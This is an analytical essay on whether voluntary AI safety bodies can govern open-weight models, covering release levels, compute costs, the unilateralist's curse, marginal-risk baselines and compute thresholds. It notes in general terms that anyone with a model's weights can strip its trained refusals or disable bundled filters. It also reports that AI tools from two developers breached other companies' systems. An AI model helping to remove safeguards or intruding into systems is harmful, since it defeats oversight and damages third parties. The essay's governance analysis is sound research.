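# Whether voluntary safety bodies can govern capabilities spread through open-weight models

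## Voluntary safety bodies, open-weight models and what governing them would mean

A voluntary safety body is an organisation or committee that tests, reviews or sets norms for AI systems but has no legal power to compel anyone outside it. Examples include industry associations, state testing institutes and companies' own safety committees. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found that most efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law.

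An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters the developer publishes for download. Anyone with enough computing power can run it, change it and pass it on, and nobody can recall the copies. A voluntary safety body therefore has to deal with a technology that spreads to people who never agreed to its rules. It is unclear what such a body can still do, or whether its influence weakens as computing power becomes easier to get. These questions are more pressing because open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it, was under a year on prominent benchmarks.

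### What a release gives away

A modern AI model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a numerical strength called a weight. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs. The trained weights, which number in the billions in a large model, are stored in a file and give the model its capabilities. Anyone with that file and suitable chips can run the model on their own machines without the developer knowing.

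Developers can release more or less than this. Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access. At the first, outsiders cannot use the model at all. Then come models that people use through an app, models that other programs can call over the internet, and models that customers can adjust without receiving the weights. These four levels are all closed, because the developer controls any access to the model. Next come open-weight releases, such as Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, followed by a few models whose makers also publish the training data and code. Only the last level, which has no restrictions on use, is fully open source. People often call the Llama models open source, but Meta releases them under a restrictive licence and does not publish the training code. The distinction between open-weight and open-source hardly matters to someone who wants to misuse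 a model, since the weights are enough, but outside researchers can study a model much better with the data and documentation.

A developer who publishes a model's weights loses control over its safeguards, the measures against misuse. Some safeguards operate outside the model. A company running a closed service can filter requests and answers, watch for suspicious patterns, ban an account, repair a flaw for every user at once, or withdraw the model. It can do none of this for a copy on someone else's computer. A developer can publish a content filter along with the weights, but users can trivially switch it off, according to *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a guide from the UK AI Security Institute, Britain's state body for testing advanced AI. Other safeguards are part of the model itself, which developers train to refuse harmful requests. These remain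 in the published copy, but anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove them.

Most people get open weights from a host, a company that stores model weights for download or runs models on its machines for customers. Hosts such as Hugging Face and GitHub can withdraw a model. This deters casual users, and the UK AI Security Institute counts it as a way to slow a model's spread, but it doesn't affect copies people have already made.

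There are still good reasons to publish weights. A hospital or law firm can run an open-weight model without sending its data to anyone, speakers of a small language can adapt one at modest cost, and many more researchers can look for flaws. Much of the debate is therefore about marginal risk, the risk an open release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. The idea is sensible, but Bengio and colleagues point out that a series of releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk and together add a great deal.

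### Training, fine-tuning and running a model

How far a capability spreads depends on how much computing power it takes to use. Training, fine-tuning and inference require very different amounts. Training builds a model from scratch, fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small amount of new data, and inference is running the model to produce answers.

The usual unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of the kind computers do with decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of such operations that go into training a model. (It is an amount of work done. The similar-looking FLOP/s is a speed.)

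As a rule of thumb, training a language model with *N* weights on *D* tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 6*ND* FLOP. A standard model uses each weight for about one multiplication and one addition per token, so processing a token takes about 2*N* FLOP. During training, the computer must also work out how to adjust every weight, which takes about another 4*N*, for a total of 6*N* per token.

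Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning all its weights on 10 million tokens, a fair amount of text, takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a millionth as much. Generating a thousand-token answer takes 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. These figures are crude. Many recent models use only part of their weights for each token, and models that reason at length before answering may produce many thousands of tokens per question. But no plausible correction would eliminate a difference of six orders of magnitude.

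Bengio and colleagues report that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and that the main stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the result of that work for free and pays only the much smaller cost of running or adapting it.

Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, lowers costs further. Bengio and colleagues cite a DeepSeek model that reportedly cost about $10,000 to fine-tune on the outputs of the larger R1, and other researchers who got strong results from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs an existing model to copy, so it cannot by itself advance the state of the art, but it can spread abilities quickly. It also works on closed models, because users can see their answers without having access to their weights.

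A compute threshold, a popular oversight tool, is an amount of training compute above which a rule or review applies. It can cover the company that trains a large model from scratch, but someone who later fine-tunes that model may use far too little compute to reach the threshold.

### Who the voluntary bodies are

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association whose board has one executive each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Annual Report* describes it as an "industry-supported non-profit" and puts its operating revenue at $3 million for 2025, up from $2 million the year before. The Forum's tasks are to identify good safety practice, support research, and help companies, governments and others share information. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to tell one another about vulnerabilities in their models, threats to those models,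 and "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

The Forum can refuse a company membership, but none of its three tasks includes approving or blocking a member's release. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work, and intends to contribute. These requirements also fit open-weight models poorly, since most people who modify a downloaded model are much too small to qualify.

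State safety institutes are public bodies that test advanced AI, mostly by agreement with developers. Britain's is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. Ministers renamed it to emphasise chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and said it would not deal with bias or freedom of speech, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Ten days later, a minister promised in a debate that the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed" (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

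The American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The latest change is mostly in wording, since the list of duties in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is nearly the 2025 list with "SI" in place of "AI". Most of its tests of open-weight models so far carry the name CAISI, which is also the more convenient name for the body as a whole.

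Taxpayers fund both institutes. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Developers take part by signing agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024 and have since renegotiated their terms, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026. Their agreements cover tests before and after release, and Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) adds that developers may hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. These versions are valuable to examine, and they are roughly what anyone can make from an open-weight model.

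Neither institute's agreements give it a veto. A developer can decline to sign, or can sign and release a model despite an unwelcome result. The institute chooses what to test and what to publish, but it may not fully control even those choices. The Associated Press reported in the same November 2026 story that CAISI had no permanent leader, that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, and that it had stopped publishing its research. The last claim needs some caution, because NIST lists several documents under the centre's newest name, including a draft guide open for comment until February 2027.

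A company's own safety committee is the only one of these bodies that may be able to stop a release outright. OpenAI, for example, funds its Safety and Security Committee and draws the members from its board. In September 2024 OpenAI said that the committee would be briefed on safety evaluations of major models and, along with the full board, could delay a launch until safety concerns were addressed. This authority covers only OpenAI's own releases, and OpenAI can presumably revoke it. Many developers also publish a written plan for handling severe risks. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that issued or updated one in 2025.

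The OpenAI arrangement is an example of committee-based oversight, in which someone submits a project or release to a group that may approve it, ask for changes or reject it. The group can review only what people are required to submit or choose to submit. OpenAI's staff must seek its approval, but rival laboratories do not have to, and someone who has downloaded a model's weights is unlikely to think of asking.

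### How voluntary is voluntary?

Some of these agreements are more voluntary than others. Summarising a comparison of several state institutes, Iyer (2024) wrote in *From Safety to Innovation* that they have "very little regulatory authority". Their place in government still gives them more leverage over companies that would rather not cooperate. A developer that sells to a government, or fears what it might legislate, has reasons to sign that the agreement does not mention.

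Recent American practice falls somewhere in this middle ground. The government settled the details of voluntary hacking tests for leading models in August 2026, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House and leading developers then made a joint commitment, which *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) described as a path towards self-regulation. President Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but ABC News noted that by November the administration had not said how it would check on them. Companies may be less free to refuse a president's request than the word "voluntary" suggests. But this pressure only works on those with something to lose in Washington, which a developer abroad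 or an anonymous user may not have.

### Five things a body might do

A body that cannot compel anyone can govern a capability only in a weaker sense than a regulator can. It might serve five functions.

A voluntary safety body might prevent a release by persuading a developer to keep the weights private. It might delay a release, either by having the model held back for more tests or through staged release, where the developer gives access to a small group, watches what happens, and widens access later. It might shape the model before release, for instance by getting the developer to filter material on biological weapons out of the training data so that the model contains less information about them. It might also measure what the model can do, or warn others, such as software companies, hospitals or governments, so that they can prepare.

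Preventing, delaying and shaping all happen before the weights are public, and all need the developer's cooperation. Success is also temporary. If one company keeps a model closed and another publishes an equally capable one ten months later, the first company's decision has delayed public access to those capabilities by ten months, and the value of that delay depends on what people do with the time.

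Measuring an open-weight model, by contrast, needs nobody's permission, because testers can download the file. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, after its open release in June 2026. But open models are harder to test in another way. Testers can examine roughly what users of a closed model will get, but for an open model they have to work out the worst version a determined person could produce by fine-tuning it. The UK AI Security Institute therefore calls for testers to do this hostile fine-tuning themselves before release.

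It is also still possible to warn people after a model's weights are released, as long as the warning reaches someone who can act on it. But the Forum's March 2025 agreement binds only its member firms, and the people most exposed to a misused open-weight model, such as hospital IT staff, are not parties to it.

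## Theoretical arguments about what a voluntary body can control

### The unilateralist's curse

A voluntary safety body could persuade almost every developer to keep a dangerous model private and still fail, because a single release makes the capability public. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe the general problem by imagining several agents who can each launch a project without the others' consent. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each misjudges the project's value by some random amount. If the project is harmful, most of them will probably notice. But whether it goes ahead depends on the most optimistic agent, and the highest of twenty estimates is usually further from the truth than the highest of three.

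The model behind this is short. Let *V* be the project's true value, and let each agent's estimate be *V* plus an independent error. Agents act if their estimate is above zero. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is smaller than *x*, an agent wrongly launches a harmful project with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*). The probability that at least one of *n* agents does so is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

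Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1. Each agent then has a 16% chance of approving the project, and with four agents, the chance that at least one of them launches it is about 50%.

Suppose that ten developers could each publish the weights of a model with some dangerous capability, and that each independently has a 10% chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If a voluntary body recruits six of them and cuts their chance to 1% each, even this large reduction only lowers the chance of a release to 38% (1 − 0.99⁶ × 0.9⁴). If none of the six published, it would still be 34%. And if one of the four outsiders favors open release and has a 90% chance of publishing, the chance of at least one release is 93% with the six members at 1% each, compared with 96% without the body.

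The body looks somewhat more effective if we measure how long it delays a release. If the same chances apply each year, the average wait for a first release is 1/*P* years. When all the outsiders are cautious, that is 1.5 years without the body and 2.6 with it, a delay of about a year. The delay is close to zero when one of the outsiders is keen to release.

The formula wrongly assumes that developers decide independently. They read the same research, run similar tests and watch one another. If their decisions were perfectly correlated, so that either all ten published or none did, the chance of a release would be 10% instead of 65%. If exactly one of them published each year, with each equally likely to be the one, it would be 100%. Each developer's own chance is 10% in all three cases, so the individual probabilities alone don't determine the total. Shared evidence probably lowers the total,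 which is a point in favour of a body that circulates test results, although a shared mistake could lead everyone to publish at once. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) concede in a note to *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, that real agents have overlapping information and may not know how many others there are, and that allowing for this would take a far more complex model.

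According to another note in the 2013 version, if there is a limit to how much anyone can underestimate a project's harm, and the actual harm exceeds that limit, nobody will launch it, however many agents there are. The curse is therefore mainly a problem for releases whose harm is open to dispute. The argument also leaves out profit. A company might judge the public harm correctly and still publish because an open model wins customers, and no amount of shared evidence will change that.

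Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. Agents can pool their information and reasoning. They can discount their own enthusiasm, because their decision only matters if everyone else is more pessimistic. (In one version of the model with four agents, each should act only if it estimates the value of acting at above 1, rather than above zero.) Or they can defer to the group's decision even when they privately disagree. A voluntary body can help with all three, for instance by circulating evidence or holding a vote. But the paper also describes a case that closely fits open-weight models. Five nations can each carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to be bound by a majority vote, and the fifth wants a vote but will go ahead whatever the result. There are decent arguments for excluding the fifth nation from the vote, but that wouldn't stop the project. National laws may not help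 either, since the country that views the project most favourably will permit it.

Giving every member of a safety body a veto would reverse the curse, so that the body blocks good models instead of letting harmful ones through. If a release needs the approval of ten reviewers, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a good model, they will block it about 65% of the time.

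Some people doubt that the unilateralist's curse does much harm. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to people invoking it to stop others from acting. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a possible counterexample, Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most of his peers with access presumably would not have. They reply that successful mavericks may be more memorable than failed ones. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the mathematics but thinks that institutions built for other purposes, such as drug trials and treaty negotiations, already catch most of the errors. He makes exceptions for small chances of disaster, badly regulated areas and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three categories.

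### The access effect and the performance effect

The number of developers who could release a dangerous model grows as training gets cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model this growth through compute efficiency, the performance a developer gets for a given investment in training. If *i* is the investment, performance is *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), where *f*ₕ converts dollars into operations and rises as chips improve, and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance and rises as algorithms improve. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

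This has two consequences. Under the access effect, a given level of performance costs less over time, so more people can reach it. Under the performance effect, a given amount of money buys more performance over time, so those who spend the most also move ahead. Pilz and colleagues illustrate both with an imaginary "Capability X". At first only the largest developer can train a model that has it, then a mid-sized company can, and eventually an individual can. By then the largest developer can train a much stronger model.

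When a voluntary body covers only the largest developers, its members will usually be the first to reach a dangerous capability, so the body can learn of it, test it and warn people before anyone else has it. Pilz and colleagues call the interval before the capability reaches malicious or careless users the critical period. But the body cannot stop training from getting cheaper for everyone else, so this period will end even if no one has used the time.

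The time before others can match a leader's capability depends partly on how fast training costs fall. Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train when a leader first reaches it, and the cost falls by two-thirds every year. Someone with $1 million will be able to train an equivalent model after a little over four years. If the cost falls by nine-tenths every year, it will take two years. Either might be enough time for a good deal of preparation.

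Few people need to wait until they can afford to train a model themselves. The basic model assumes that people can only use models they have trained, but Pilz and colleagues drop this assumption later in the paper. A developer can publish an equivalent model's weights, or a thief can steal them. The warning period is therefore the shortest of three times: until outsiders can afford the training, until someone publishes the weights, and until someone steals them. For most users, the limit is the capability lag between open-weight developers and the leaders. If an open-weight developer matches the leaders within ten months, an individual who would have needed four years to train an equivalent model can use one within ten months.

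The warning gets longer as the leading companies widen their lead, which they have been doing by spending more and keeping their best algorithms secret. It gets shorter where performance has a ceiling. Programs could already recognise over 99% of handwritten digits in the early 2000s, for example, which left little room to stay ahead. Developers may also not notice a dangerous capability until after they have released the model. Some capabilities may be developed entirely outside the leading companies, since a specialised biology model can be cheap to train. Pilz and colleagues put the training compute of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at about a thousandth of that of GPT-3, a language model from the same year. A body that watches only the largest training runs would miss later models like AlphaFold.

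The leading companies could also agree to pause, but Pilz and colleagues think this is likely to work only while few developers have access to the capability. During a long pause, more developers would still gain access (the access effect), and the companies that paused would gradually lose the lead that made the pause effective. Sustaining the pause might require global coordination and strict oversight of computing power, which would need governments.

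### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Both arguments so far assume the release would be harmful. If it would do more good than harm, the unilateralist's curse largely disappears, since one developer willing to release is enough to provide the benefit. So a voluntary body needs some way to tell which releases are harmful.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) propose judging each kind of misuse by its marginal risk, in six steps. An analyst should identify the threat and the people behind it, establish how serious the risk already is without open models, and establish what defences already exist. The analyst should then examine the evidence that open models add to the risk, estimate how easily new defences could deal with the added risk, and state the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier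 studies, on subjects from email scams to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They added that this didn't make the studies wrong, only insufficient to show an increased risk.

They also applied the method to two cases. They found that open models added little risk in the automated search for software vulnerabilities, but considerable risk in the making of sexualised fake images of real people. The first finding dates from February 2024 and concerns much weaker models than today's, so it can't be used to judge the risk today. Still, because the two findings differed, a blanket judgement on open weights would have been wrong about one of the cases.

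Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argue that developers should not open-source some highly capable models, "at least not initially". They accept that open-source software has been a great benefit, partly because publishing the code lets defenders find and repair flaws, but they doubt that this holds for highly capable models. A flaw in a model is slow to study and hard to fix, and users may never install the improved version. Attackers can also remove a model's safeguards and fine-tune it to add new abilities. If a model could seriously help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, these disadvantages could outweigh the benefits of openness.

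The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Kapoor and colleagues do not predict that marginal risk will stay low, and Seger and colleagues thought that the models of 2023 had probably not reached the most dangerous level. The main question is what to do when the evidence is incomplete. A developer that publishes anyway may learn of a serious harm only when it can no longer withdraw the model, but if it withholds the model, the public may lose large benefits because of a danger that never existed. The six steps cannot settle this because, as Kapoor and colleagues say themselves, their framework offers no way to trade benefits against risks and does not cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

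The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described broad agreement by January 2025 that marginal risk was the right test for openness, but there was much less agreement about the baseline for measuring this extra risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations it identified with published safety frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) explicitly or implicitly compared their models with competitors' models. This means these companies might weaken their safeguards if a rival released a similar model with weaker ones.

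It is plausible that a safeguard does little good when the same capabilities are available elsewhere without one. But Williams and colleagues show that this argument depends on several demanding conditions. A company must judge a rival's capabilities correctly, when it struggles to judge its own. It must also know which safeguards the rival uses, including those the rival keeps secret. And the harm must not grow with the number of users, although harm from accidents such as bad medical advice surely does. If these conditions don't hold, the added risks compound, and an increase of 5% per release doubles the risk after fifteen releases.

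This is another reason to doubt the independence assumption. In the earlier example, one keen outsider made a release almost certain. If the six members measure themselves against competitors, that release also gives them a reason to relax their own safeguards, so an outsider can weaken the body's influence over its own members.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge an open release against the developer's previous one. One alternative is a fixed baseline from before modern AI, such as the technology of 2023. But once a capability is freely available, using a fixed baseline still means attributing the whole danger to the next model that has it, even if withholding that model would protect nobody. It seems best to report both figures, so that readers can see the accumulated risk as well as the latest addition. *Distinguishing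 Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers were inconsistent about which kind of baseline they used, and recommends that they at least state which one it is.

A voluntary body is well suited to setting a shared baseline for judging risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that companies lack one, whereas most mature safety-critical industries judge risk against a stable baseline. An industry association could publish a baseline and ask members to report against it without any outsider's consent.

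A voluntary body might even win over some developers outside it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* jointly for the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, the open-weight developer behind GLM-5.2. They argue that a given capability should trigger concern earlier in an open model than in a closed one, because the developer will have no controls to fall back on after release. The framework is not binding, but it shows that an open-weight developer can help write a stricter standard for open models.

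### Non-proliferation against resilience

If capabilities are going to spread anyway, perhaps a safety body should put less effort into non-proliferation, which tries to keep dangerous capabilities in few hands, and more into resilience, which tries to make society able to withstand their misuse.

Kapoor and colleagues use fake sexual images as an example of resilience. The image models run on an ordinary laptop or phone, so keeping them out of circulation is generally not feasible. But hosts can remove versions fine-tuned to make such images, and social media platforms can take down the images themselves. Similarly, Pilz and colleagues suggest that companies selling synthetic DNA could screen their orders, so that knowing how to make a pathogen is not enough to make one. Both defences work at a later step that the misuser still has to get through.

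Another advantage of resilience is that open weights can contribute to it. Tse and colleagues point out that defenders can run an open model on their own systems to look for vulnerabilities, without depending on a few closed providers. Restricting access to open models would take them away from defenders, such as hospitals, as well as from attackers.

The standard reply is that adaptation cannot prevent some harms, because defence may take too long or no adequate defence may exist. Pilz and colleagues give the example of models that predict protein behaviour. Even the best model may not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone designed with a weaker one, so having it would be little help. Other defences might work but require unpleasant measures, such as monitoring private messages to detect AI-driven manipulation.

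Suppose hospitals need eighteen months to replace some vulnerable software, and an open-weight model that can exploit it will appear in ten. They will be exposed for eight months, or five if a voluntary body persuades the developer to wait another three. Non-proliferation and resilience are therefore partly complements, since delay is useful when defenders use the time to prepare. Seger and colleagues similarly allow that a model too risky to open today may become safe to open later, as society's defences improve.

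But the three months don't help if the hospitals have no money to act, and they help little if no defence is possible, because the delay then only postpones the harm. Pilz and colleagues think governments may need to prepare restrictions in advance for capabilities that can't be defended against. A voluntary body can help identify these capabilities, but it is poorly suited to the permanent containment they would require.

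### Tiered release, legitimacy and the open-weight paradox

Several recent papers examine options between publishing a model's weights and withholding them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiered release, in which a model becomes more widely available as its developer demonstrates that this is safe. Most models would stay open. A model above some danger threshold but with clear scientific value would go only to verified researchers, vetted much as medical databases such as UK Biobank vet their users. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that does not give them the weights. Safety institutes would lead work on thresholds and test methods. The paper accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

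Tiered release suits a voluntary body because setting standards and vetting researchers need no legal power over outsiders. The weak point is the tier in which researchers download the weights. If 500 researchers each have a one in a thousand chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is 39%, by the same formula as before. Leaks of medical records are also serious, but leaked weights give whoever obtains them a working tool. The sandbox avoids this problem by keeping the weights in one place, but it rules out some research. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that one company can still publish freely what another considers too dangerous to open.

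It also matters who gave the body its authority. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies six tests from political theory to six arrangements for governing AI, including the UK AI Security Institute and the leading companies' voluntary commitments. Two especially relevant tests are legitimacy, which requires a body to give reasons that the people bound by its decisions could reasonably accept, and non-domination, which requires that the people affected can challenge those decisions. Across the six cases, Rost found these two under strain more consistently than the ability to correct a system or to withstand shocks.

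This is one analyst's judgement of six cases. Rost also acknowledges that the voluntary commitments cover the most capable systems and have the weakest institutional design, so the comparison cannot show which of the two causes the strain. The worry is still reasonable. The 2013 version of the unilateralist paper warns that helping powerful groups to coordinate can be bad for everyone else, and gives the example of a criminal cartel that would do less harm if its bosses cooperated less. An industry association is not a criminal cartel, but members that sell access to closed models do have a commercial interest in discouraging free alternatives. On the other hand, a developer that publishes a dangerous model without asking anyone also gives the people affected no say.

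*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) makes the most direct case against restriction, arguing that it can defeat its own purpose. Most countries cannot train a leading model, and many lack suitable chips even for running one, so downloading an open-weight model is one of their few routes to AI that they control. If rich countries or companies close that route without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud services and providers beyond the reach of Western rules, which moves the risk to places where fewer people can see it.

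Gomes's evidence for this is indirect. He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of export-controlled chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both show people getting round restrictions, but neither shows what happens when a developer withholds a model's weights. The argument also depends on users having a comparable open model to switch to. If one already exists, withholding another will mostly send users to it, but if none exists, they have no equivalent, at least until someone catches up. The paradox is therefore strongest for capabilities that have already spread and weakest for the newest ones, which voluntary bodies most want to delay.

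Gomes's own solution is to build supervision into chips, which would keep a verifiable record of large training runs. This would not cover chips already in use, and it needs a few manufacturers to cooperate, which he considers a greater obstacle than the engineering. One of his proposed rules would also restrict the most capable models to approved running copies. It is hard to see how a model under that rule could still be open-weight in the ordinary sense.

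### What the arguments need from measurement

Whether a voluntary body is useful or nearly powerless depends on how soon an open-weight model copies a new capability and how long defenders need to prepare, and theory cannot determine either. If the copy arrives after ten months and defenders need six, a body that covers only the leading companies may be enough, provided it warns people promptly. If defenders need three years, the same body leaves them exposed for more than two.

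Researchers can measure the cost of training or adapting a model, which determines how many people to count in the unilateralist's formula. They can also measure the capability lag, at least on particular tests. Marginal risk is harder to measure, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes it as unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones. The chance that the least cautious capable developer will publish is probably the hardest number to obtain, since no laboratory test can reveal it and the developer may not know it either.

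## Measurements of the computing power needed and who can get it

Whether computing power is coming within reach of individuals depends on what they want to do with it. A gaming computer can already run a small open-weight model, but training a model to match the best of 2026 costs tens of millions of dollars or more. The cost of fine-tuning ranges from a few dollars to millions, depending on how much the user wants to change.

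### How fast training gets cheaper

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Three of the five researchers work at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, and the other two work at Google DeepMind.

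It is hard to measure this over several years because benchmarks wear out. An old model gets almost nothing on a hard new test, and a new model gets nearly everything right on an easy old one. Ho and colleagues therefore put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using the formula

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α describes how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

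They then relate capability to training compute, *F*:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

The number *k* measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. Comparisons between models of different sizes that shared a training recipe, from three generations of Meta's Llama, gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

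The sixfold figure is very uncertain, mainly because it depends heavily on *k*. The first Llama family implies a fivefold yearly gain, Llama 2 implies fourfold, and Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. The full range is from no gain to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. Without it, the estimate would be four- or fivefold.

The method also assumes that better algorithms help small training runs as much as large ones, which may be wrong. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many innovations do little at small scales and become more useful as training compute grows. In his made-up example, a technique improves efficiency by 10% in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. If so, someone with a small budget would benefit much less from recent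 progress than the leading companies do.

### What a large training run costs

A rough calculation illustrates what these rates would mean for access, though it is not a forecast. Suppose a data-centre graphics chip (GPU) performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the top speed of Nvidia's H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. That is about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then take 2.9 million GPU-days and, if each chip rents for $2 an hour, cost about $139 million.

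The cost of reaching the same capability later depends on the yearly gain in efficiency:

| Yearly gain | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | $139 million | $139 million |
| Threefold | $5.1 million | $570,000 |
| Sixfold | $640,000 | $18,000 |
| Twentyfold | $17,000 | $43 |

The last row is absurd, which is a good reason not to extrapolate the highest estimates for long. But even the difference between threefold and sixfold is large. After five years, the threefold rate would let a small company do the run, while the sixfold rate would let a fairly determined individual do it in about seven weeks on eight rented chips.

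The rental price is a weak point in the calculation because it moves with demand, and short contracts usually cost more per hour than long ones. At $4 an hour, every figure doubles. The speed could change too. *My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay, suggests that leading developers now mostly train in 8-bit arithmetic, which would halve the costs because an H100 does it about twice as fast.

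The example's assumptions are roughly consistent with one publicly reported training cost. Anthropic told the academic Ethan Mollick that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train and did not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model, according to a note by Mollick quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025). At the example's prices, $30 million buys about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

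The example leaves out failed runs, experiments, data and salaries, which can easily cost more than the final run. It also assumes that the price of computing stays constant, although chips keep improving, and that whoever does the training knows the latest methods. Companies keep many of these methods secret, so an outsider may have to wait for someone to publish them.

### What efficiency does to compute thresholds

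As an example of efficiency gains, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the state of the art. A rule that applied only above 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore miss most of this leading company's 2026 models.

The 10²⁶ threshold might still cover the largest models. A commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, to exceed 10²⁶. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses about 10²⁷ for Mythos, but this is an outsider's estimate, and Anthropic says outsiders have generally guessed too high.

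Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute is the best available first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, even if the thresholds are imprecise. Compute tends to rise with capability and is easy to calculate. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. Since compute costs money, a threshold also spares small developers. They would use the threshold to trigger notification and testing, and let the test results determine what precautions a developer has to take.

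The researcher Sara Hooker is much more sceptical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her calling the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler reply that her paper lacks nuance about what thresholds are for. Even if a threshold is a poor measure of danger, it can be useful if officials use it only to decide where to look first.

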